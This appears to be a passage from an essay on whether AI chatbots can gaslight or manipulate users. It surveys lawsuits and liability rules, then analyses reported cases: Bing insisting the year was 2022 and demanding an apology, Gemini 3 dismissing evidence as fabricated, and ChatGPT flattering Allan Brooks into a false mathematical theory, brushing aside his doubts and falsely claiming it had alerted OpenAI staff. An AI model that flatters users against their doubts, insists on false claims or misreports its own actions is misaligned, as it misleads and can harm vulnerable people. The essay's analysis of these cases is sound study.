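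Irene would have more trouble proving an injury than Irwin, who spent time in hospital. Her main evidence is the extra phone calls she makes to her daughter, and American courts have traditionally been reluctant to compensate purely emotional harm caused by carelessness.

### Rulings, settlements and defences

The best-known ruling so far came in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company after her teenage son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her design-defect claim. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the judge rejected the company's argument that software can never be a product. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the design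 was defective.

The cases against OpenAI are moving slowly. In February 2026, the California Superior Court brought together 12 of them, including those of Brooks and Irwin, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported in August that a judge had appointed lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs. The court doesn't seem to have ruled on the claims themselves.

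In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's suit. The judge considered only whether the case overlapped too much with one in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge did not rule on whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths.

In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence might work for a single crime that a user kept to himself, but it would work less well for Pippin, which had ignored earlier complaints about the same behaviour.

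OpenAI also blames misuse. In November 2025, it argued that 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose parents sued the company over his suicide, had broken its rules and bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards. Companies usually have to plan for foreseeable misuse, so the strength of this defence depends on how predictable Raine's behaviour was. The defence wouldn't apply in Irene's case, because she didn't misuse Robin.

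A third defence is freedom of speech. In Garcia's case, the judge wasn't prepared to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech at that early stage. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a victim's widow arguing against the same defence in the Florida State case. A company could hardly claim both that its chatbot means nothing by its words and that the chatbot has a right to speak. But it could rely on its users' right to receive information, which doesn't require the chatbot to mean anything.

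Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. Companies therefore can't use a responsibility gap as an excuse, whether or not philosophers think one exists.

### State governments and the Federal Trade Commission

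State governments can also sue companies without representing a particular injured user. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. In June, during an earlier investigation by several states, OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it took their concerns seriously and was cooperating.

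The states also complain that OpenAI wrongly presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". This complaint may matter more for gaslighting, because people who overrate a chatbot are quicker to doubt themselves. If Pippin had advertised Robin as a friend who never forgets, a state could call the advertisement deceptive without measuring anyone's self-trust.

Intent can still affect the penalty. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 for each *wilful* violation, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, though it doesn't need to prove wilfulness to get a court order stopping a deceptive practice.

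The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, is also investigating. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from both companies. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of gaslighting users.

A practice is deceptive under the FTC's standard if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Neither test requires intent. But under a 1980 FTC policy, emotional harm alone doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair, so Irene's loss of self-trust would again be a weak basis for a case.

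### Companion laws and the draft SAFE AI Act

California and New York have laws about companion chatbots. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, while California requires a notice if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Californians who suffer an injury because a company broke the law can sue the company, but in New York only the attorney general can enforce the rules.

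Neither law would have helped Irene much, because she wasn't suicidal and already knew that Robin was a machine. Pippin could have followed both laws and still kept its instruction never to admit forgetting. California's law also excludes chatbots that businesses use only for internal or customer-service tasks, so the HR employee could not rely on it.

In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains. In early December 2026 it was still a discussion draft. The proposal may not cover Irene, because someone who talks to a chatbot herself isn't obviously a "third party". Soelberg's mother would be one, but a court would have to decide whether ChatGPT's messages to her son were an "action" against her. The wording fits AI agents that break into another company's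 computers better than it fits chatbots that make their users doubt themselves.

The table compares these rules, using the Commission's interpretation of the EU's ban.

| Rule | Whose intent matters | What effect someone must show | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Nobody's | An impaired decision that causes significant harm, or is likely to | Provider or deployer |
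| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody's | Injury, medically recognised psychological damage, or certain losses of property or data | Mainly the manufacturer |
| Texas AI law | The developer's or deployer's | None, if the aim was to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime | Developer or deployer |
| US defective design and failure to warn | Nobody's | An injury that the defect or missing warning caused | Companies that make or sell the product |
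| US negligence | Nobody's, unless the claim rests on a crime that requires intent | A foreseeable injury that carelessness caused | Whoever was careless |
| State laws on unfair or deceptive practices | Usually nobody's, though Florida's penalties require wilfulness | A practice that misleads consumers or treats them unfairly | The business |
| FTC rules | Nobody's | Likely deception, or substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid | The business |
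| California and New York companion laws | Nobody's | A missing notice or safety procedure, plus an injury if a Californian sues | The chatbot's operator |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Nobody's | A model's harmful action against a third party | Developer |

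## Three exchanges judged from start to finish

The cases of the HR employee and Irene are hypothetical, so their records are complete. Real complaints usually consist of screenshots and the user's memories, so some of the six questions about a case can't be answered firmly. The first two exchanges below are real. The third is invented, and the chatbot in it is right, so an account of gaslighting that includes it must be too broad.

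### Bing and the year 2022

In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing nearby. The film had been in cinemas since December. According to Fortune (2023), Bing replied that it wasn't out yet: "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022." Bing then gave the year as 2022. When the user pointed to the date on their phone, Bing suggested that the phone was faulty or had the wrong settings.

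Bing also claimed authority. It said it had "many reliable sources of information" and added "Please don't doubt me", as Fast Company Middle East reported. By the end, according to NDTV, it called the user "wrong, confused, and rude" and suggested that the user apologize.

Bing's claim was false, and it strongly challenged the user's competence. Healthy people often get the day of the month wrong, but they rarely get the year wrong in February and keep insisting they're right. The amended version of Kirk-Giannini's definition also requires that the user give significant weight to what Bing says. This user apparently didn't, since they kept arguing, so Bing probably didn't gaslight them. The same replies could have gaslit someone who trusted Bing and was already unsure of dates.

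We can't tell whether Bing was trying to win. Its demand for an apology makes it look that way, but a model can write an offended person's lines without being offended, and the screenshots don't show what Bing would have done if circumstances had changed.

Bing probably compared two dates wrongly and then wrote replies that fitted its mistake. Missing information doesn't explain the mistake, because Bing had just given the correct date itself, and it also did so when asked directly, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses*. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a chatbot's confidence may depend more on sycophancy and consistency with its earlier statements than on accuracy. The scolding may have come from human quarrels in the training text, and nothing suggests that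 training had favoured it because it made people back down.

Nobody seems to have recorded how the user felt afterwards. In another conversation, the same chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he didn't love his wife, and Roose had trouble sleeping that night. The psychoanalyst Robin Stern, who wrote *The Gaslight Effect*, finds clear examples of gaslighting behaviour in that conversation in *Can AI Gaslight You?* (2023). But Stern doesn't consider it an abusive gaslighting relationship, because it lasted about two hours and had a definite end.

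The same distinction applies to the argument about the year. An abusive partner can repeat the same accusation every evening, but Bing's user, like Gurko, could close the chat window. Stern also describes the gaslighter as actively trying to make someone second-guess themselves, and neither conversation shows that Bing was trying to do that.

Institutions played little part, because everything around the user confirmed that it was 2023. Microsoft was responsible for releasing the chatbot to the public, and could easily have tested how it handled an argument about the date. Microsoft did restrict conversations with Bing soon after the strange replies came to light, which counts in its favour. The user did nothing wrong by insisting on the right year.

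### What has changed since Bing

Chatbots were still denying the date in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 before its release and couldn't convince it that the year was 2025. He showed it news articles and images, but it insisted that they were fabricated. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his post, in which he wrote that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it also accused him of gaslighting it.

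Unlike Bing, Gemini 3 lacked information, because its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. Once it could go online, it accepted the date and apologised. But missing information doesn't explain why it rejected the evidence Karpathy gave it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, may help explain this. When its author asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events, a summary of the model's reasoning showed it treating 2025 as "a purely fictional scenario". If it did the same with Karpathy, it would have treated a real news article as part of the fiction.

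Investigators had no such summary for Bing. This one may be an imperfect record of what the model was doing, but it suggests that the model misread the situation rather than planned to unsettle the user.

In at least some of these exchanges, the blame has also shifted from the user to outside sources. Bing blamed the user's phone and manners. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, when *Wired* asked about Nicolás Maduro's capture in January 2026, ChatGPT blamed the "confusion" on sources such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. The AI search engine Perplexity gave a similar explanation. Its spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so devoted less computing power to the answer. Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

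Columbia Journalism Review warns that such replies could persuade people that somebody has manipulated them. That harm would differ from the one Bing threatened. A reader who accepts ChatGPT's explanation loses trust in the news, but loses trust in herself only if she concludes that she is easily fooled. Being called rude by a chatbot would convince few people that their phone had the wrong year, whereas ChatGPT's polite reply gives the reader a plausible story about how she came to be wrong, so it may do more damage overall.

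Getting a chatbot to back down doesn't settle the matter either, because a concession made without evidence is no more reliable than the denial before it. ChatGPT eventually conceded to Abe Gurko that Zohran Mamdani was mayor. But when Gurko showed it the finished article about the exchange, it denied this again and warned that the piece couldn't be published as written. In May 2026, ChatGPT made a concession about Mamdani to the user behind In That Howling Infinite, then said it had overcorrected and had no evidence for its new position.

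### Allan Brooks and "chronoarithmics"

Allan Brooks, a recruiter and father of three in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for years when he asked it about the number pi on 6 May 2025. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes what followed. Brooks said that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". After 36 messages, it was comparing him to the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy. Together they developed "chronoarithmics", a supposed theory of numbers that change over time.

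ChatGPT soon told Brooks that they had broken modern encryption and that he should warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and many cryptographers, almost none of whom replied. ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking the street before he left the house. He was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and barely eating.

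Brooks had doubts from the beginning. He hadn't finished high school, and he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." He asked for its honest opinion of his ideas more than 50 times, according to Futurism. A week in, he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in some kind of role-play, and it told him he was "deep in the woods of something real". When his older brother suspected mania, ChatGPT explained at length why the brother was wrong and offered to help write a simpler version of the story for the brother.

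Brooks also consulted Google's Gemini. It first answered that *if* the theory worked, he would be a modern Einstein, which he and ChatGPT treated as encouragement. On 24 May, he described his situation more neutrally, as a hypothetical, and Gemini put the chance of such a discovery at close to zero. He spent half an hour passing each chatbot's arguments to the other before ChatGPT wrote that the discovery wasn't real.

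### Whether flattery can be gaslighting

The obvious objection to calling this gaslighting is that ChatGPT made Brooks more confident. He came to believe that his mind was extraordinary, whereas Gregory persuades Paula that she can't trust hers. Paula needs someone to confirm that she was right about the lamps, while Brooks needed someone to tell him his mathematics was wrong. If "gaslighting" covered any false praise that makes people overconfident, the word would no longer distinguish people who have lost trust in themselves.

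The amended definition also excludes most of what ChatGPT wrote. It requires a claim that would, if true, be strong evidence of the hearer's incompetence. "You have made a great discovery" would, if true, be evidence of competence. Even "you are wrong to doubt it" wouldn't be strong evidence of incompetence, since a sensible person would doubt that he had made a great discovery.

But Brooks was right to doubt. He wrote, "This can't be real. I have lost my mind." The first sentence was true, but ChatGPT talked him out of it with compliments. It gave him no good reason to distrust his judgment, yet he carried on. In this one respect, ChatGPT did to Brooks what Gregory does to Paula when she correctly notices that the lamps have dimmed.

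Brooks also came to depend on ChatGPT to tell him whether he was sane, which people normally judge for themselves with help from those around them. He kept asking it, so he wasn't relying much on his own ability to tell. He might have relied on his brother instead, but ChatGPT had explained away his brother's concern, and Brooks began playing the theory down when the two brothers spoke. Bagnoli's account of gaslighting emphasises this kind of isolation. A person can therefore be very sure of his conclusions while losing trust in his own ability to check them.

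Brooks faced the reverse of the dilemma in Kirk-Giannini's account. The wife in *Gas Light* must conclude that she is losing her mind if she believes her husband, whereas Brooks had to conclude that he had been losing his if he disbelieved ChatGPT. Each day that he told more people about the theory, he had more to lose by disbelieving it.

So flattery can be part of gaslighting, but being wrongly convinced that you are a genius is not the same as distrusting yourself. Whether flattery is gaslighting depends on how the flatterer responds to the person's doubts. Suppose ChatGPT had told Brooks that dropping out of school had taught him to underrate himself, so he should never trust his own sense that something was wrong. That would have flattered him while attacking his ability to judge. The replies that Milton quotes don't go that far. They treat his doubts as a natural reaction to something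 new, not as a sign that his judgment is defective. Manipulation therefore seems a better description of the exchange as a whole, though a few replies come close to gaslighting.

### Why ChatGPT kept reassuring him

ChatGPT's behaviour is closer to what Cheng and colleagues call "social sycophancy" than to simple agreement. In social sycophancy, a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, sometimes even while rejecting what the user explicitly claims. The sycophantic chatbot in the model by Chandra and colleagues supports whichever view the user has just stated, so it would have agreed when Brooks said that the discovery couldn't be real. ChatGPT disagreed with his doubts and supported his hopes.

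A model can flatter without a strategy, so reassurance on this scale need not mean that it planned to keep Brooks talking. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) warns against assuming that machine sycophancy works like human sycophancy, which is strategic flattery, usually by someone who wants something from a superior.

When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it did confess, producing documents with titles such as "gaslighting log" that described how it had misled him. The confession is very weak evidence of what it had been doing, let alone of an intention, because a system that tends to go along with users will go along with an accusation too. ChatGPT was also still making up things that would satisfy him. It told him that it had escalated his case to people at OpenAI, and when he asked for proof, it claimed that the conversation had automatically triggered an internal alert, according to Futurism.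 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the chats, knew that ChatGPT had no such function, and OpenAI confirmed this.

Training on users' approval is a likely source of the reassurance. OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic update to GPT-4o about a week before Brooks asked about pi, so the update can't be the whole explanation, and the version that replaced it must have been prone to flattery as well. If raters rewarded flattery because it felt good, ChatGPT flattered Brooks partly because flattery bypasses people's judgment, which meets Pepp and colleagues' condition for manipulation. Only OpenAI's training records could confirm that raters rewarded flattery for this reason.

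An update in April 2025 also contributed. It let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats, so it could return to things that mattered to Brooks, such as his feeling that he was destined for something greater.

Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that the tools flagged unwavering agreement in 86 per cent of ChatGPT's messages and praise for Brooks's uniqueness in 91 per cent. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, and also found markers of sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages. But the study covered only people who reported harm, and left out logs with no sign of delusion. Without a comparison group, we can't tell from the figure how much of the harm sycophancy caused.

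### Osler's distributed delusions

Brooks and ChatGPT developed his false belief together. He supplied the idea about changing numbers, ChatGPT supplied the theory's supposed results, and each reply gave him more to build on. We usually say that a chatbot hallucinates *at* us when it produces a false answer. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) proposes that people can also hallucinate *with* a chatbot, through exchanges like this one.

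The account builds on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across a person and the things she uses to think. The standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook of addresses as other people use their memory. Osler imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot instead. If the chatbot adds an invented museum to his list of favourite places, and perhaps a generated picture of him there, he may come to "remember" visiting it, so that the error becomes part of how he remembers and not just a wrong answer he has read.

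In other cases the false belief starts with the user. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was an assassin from the *Star Wars* universe. In the weeks before, he had discussed the plan with Sarai, his Replika chatbot companion, which called it "very wise" and assured him that he was well trained. Sarai answered him as a partner would, whereas a notebook would only have stored the plan. Osler argues that these responses made a private fantasy feel like a shared reality.

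People depend on one another for this sense of sharing a world. Osler's example is hearing a ringing noise and asking a partner whether they hear it too. If someone flatly denied seeing the mug on the table, we would wonder whether something was wrong with our eyes or with them. The same need for confirmation explains both real exchanges, in which Bing denied something its user could see and ChatGPT confirmed something Brooks only hoped was true. Osler adds that people can respond to a chatbot as a "quasi-Other" without believing it is a person, so Brooks needn't have been confused about what ChatGPT was.

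Chail was psychotic when doctors assessed him, but Brooks had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). Osler uses "delusion" loosely, without requiring a diagnosis, so it can cover both men. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that doesn't yield to contrary evidence. That definition fits Brooks less well, because he gave up his belief after half an hour of argument between two chatbots. But he had kept it despite his brother's warning and the experts' silence, so applying the stricter definition to him isn't unreasonable.

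Critics of distributed cognition may reply that only Brooks held the beliefs and ChatGPT merely influenced him. Osler accepts that the practical lessons still apply if the theory is rejected. The main lesson for judging a case is to read the whole conversation. No single compliment in the Brooks transcript looks very harmful, and someone who searched it only for false statements would miss how the replies took the place of his other ways of checking.

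Osler's account describes how a belief forms, so it doesn't establish who is to blame. It also suggests that such cases will continue, because a chatbot can't check what people tell it about their own lives. If a user says her mother is hiding an inheritance in Switzerland, the chatbot has only her word for it. This limitation wouldn't excuse OpenAI much in Brooks's case, because whether he had broken modern encryption was a question about mathematics, and Gemini answered it correctly once he stopped asking leading questions.

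### The harm to Brooks and who answers for it

Brooks lost nearly three weeks to the theory, damaged his reputation with people he had hoped to impress, and frightened his family. He stopped believing the theory on 24 May, but he may have begun to lose trust in himself then. Fortune reports that he was shaken and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since he had just learned how far he could be led. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that information shaped to fit people's hypotheses makes them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. If that is right, this can happen to anyone, and the evidence did not justify his fear of a disorder.

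This delayed effect is the best argument for classing flattery with gaslighting. Flattery can leave a person doubting his own mind, even though it first raises his confidence. But this user's doubt came from discovering the truth, which ChatGPT's flattery had obscured, whereas a gaslighting victim's doubt normally fades when she discovers the truth.

The institutions Brooks wrote to didn't gaslight him. They get many strange messages, and nobody there had a duty to assess chronoarithmics. But their silence left ChatGPT as almost the only one answering him, and the silence was easy to read as secrecy once he believed an agency was watching.

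OpenAI both developed and deployed the model, so no other company shares the blame. It knew about this kind of harm, having just withdrawn an update because it flattered users. It had tools that could detect the pattern, though it may not have run them on every conversation. It also gained a subscriber, because ChatGPT told Brooks that he needed a paid plan to continue. Nothing shows that training rewarded such suggestions, but OpenAI should still expect to be asked whether it did.

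After Brooks complained, a member of OpenAI's support staff acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards". The company later released GPT-5, which it designed to be less sycophantic, and the change angered some users. In Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, Osler says that companies also have a financial reason to resist such changes, because most of their profits depend on engagement. This is a reason to judge OpenAI more by how its models behave in long conversations than by its announcements.

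Brooks himself deserves little blame. He asked for honesty again and again, showed the exchanges to friends, and found the check that worked.

### A chatbot that is right

Hanne tells her calendar assistant that her eye appointment is on 18 June. It replies that the clinic's email gives 11 June, shows her the email, and adds that the 18th is her follow-up call, so the two dates are easy to mix up. Hanne reads the email and realises she misremembered.

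An account that calls this exchange gaslighting is mistaken. The assistant changed Hanne's belief and perhaps made her a little less sure of her memory for dates, but it gave her a good reason for both. Whether it had an intention doesn't matter, because at worst it was trying to get her to turn up on the right day. It based its reply on the email, which testers could confirm by changing the date in the email and checking whether the reply changed too. No institution put pressure on her, and nobody is responsible for any harm.

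This test is too easy for most accounts, since pointing out one wrong date hardly challenges anyone's competence. Suppose instead that this is the fifth appointment Hanne has mixed up this month. She asks whether this is unusual, and the assistant replies, correctly, that she made no such mistakes last year and might mention it to her doctor. Now the claim is strong evidence of a problem with her memory. The loosened version of Kirk-Giannini's definition would count this reply as gaslighting, just as it did when the HR chatbot correctly relied on the log. Hill's draft proposal would count it as gaslighting if a friend told her the same thing. The amended version excludes both the assistant's reply and the friend's.

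In a third version, Hanne makes one mistake, reads the email and decides that she is losing her mind. The assistant's reply has led her to distrust herself without good reason, which seems to fit the definition of gaslighting. But the definition only works if "without good reason" applies to the doubt that the treatment invites, not to every conclusion an anxious person draws from it. A good assistant would still try to reassure her.

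Whether the assistant gaslighted her doesn't depend on how polite it was. If it had been as rude as Bing but right about the date, it would have been unpleasant, but it wouldn't have been gaslighting her. Inventing the email would have been much worse, even if the assistant had been courteous about it.

### Verdicts by account

"Not shown" means that the account requires an aim, but the record contains no good evidence of that aim. The last column includes the version in which Hanne has mixed up five appointments.

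| Account | Bing | Brooks | Hanne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramson and Spear on gaslighting | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| McDonald on gaslighting | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| Kirk-Giannini's own definition | Probably not | No | No |
| Amended definition | Probably not, but yes for a user who trusted it | No, apart from borderline replies | No |
| Loosened definition without the amendment about evidence | Same as above | Same as above | Yes, after five mistakes |
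| Pohlhaus on gaslighting | Yes | Partly | No |
| Baron, and Susser and colleagues, on manipulation | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| Pepp and colleagues on manipulation | No sign of it | Probably | No |
| Klenk on manipulation | Unclear | Probably | Depends on why it shows the email |

The accounts disagree about Bing because they focus on different parties. Abramson, Spear and McDonald look for an intention in the speaker, which the screenshots can't establish. Bing's charge that the user was rude comes closest to McDonald's idea, because it recasts an ordinary correction as an offence. Kirk-Giannini's definition and the amended one depend partly on the hearer, who apparently gave Bing's word little weight. Pohlhaus looks only at the pressure, and Bing applied plenty, whether or not it worked.

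In the Brooks case, the main disagreement is between accounts of gaslighting and accounts of manipulation, because a chatbot can use praise to bypass someone's judgment without telling him that his judgment is bad. The verdict under Pohlhaus's definition is "partly" because ChatGPT pressed Brooks to ignore his accurate sense that something was wrong, and the definition doesn't require the pressure to challenge his competence.

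The accounts of manipulation also lead to different verdicts on ChatGPT's flattery of Brooks. The transcript can't establish an aim, but training on approval probably explains the flattery. That is enough to make it manipulation for Pepp and colleagues, but not for Baron or for Susser and colleagues. On Klenk's account, it is also manipulation if ChatGPT would have sent Brooks whatever pleased him, true or not. Bing is a harder case for Klenk because it was supposed to inform people and may just have done so very badly, though its demand for an apology doesn't reveal a reason for anything.

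The loosened definition is wrong about Hanne's exchange. If the assistant showed her the email only because users rate that highly, Klenk's account could count the reply as manipulation, for the same reason as the accurate workload chart. That would be a reason to check the assistant's next reply, but not to object to this one.
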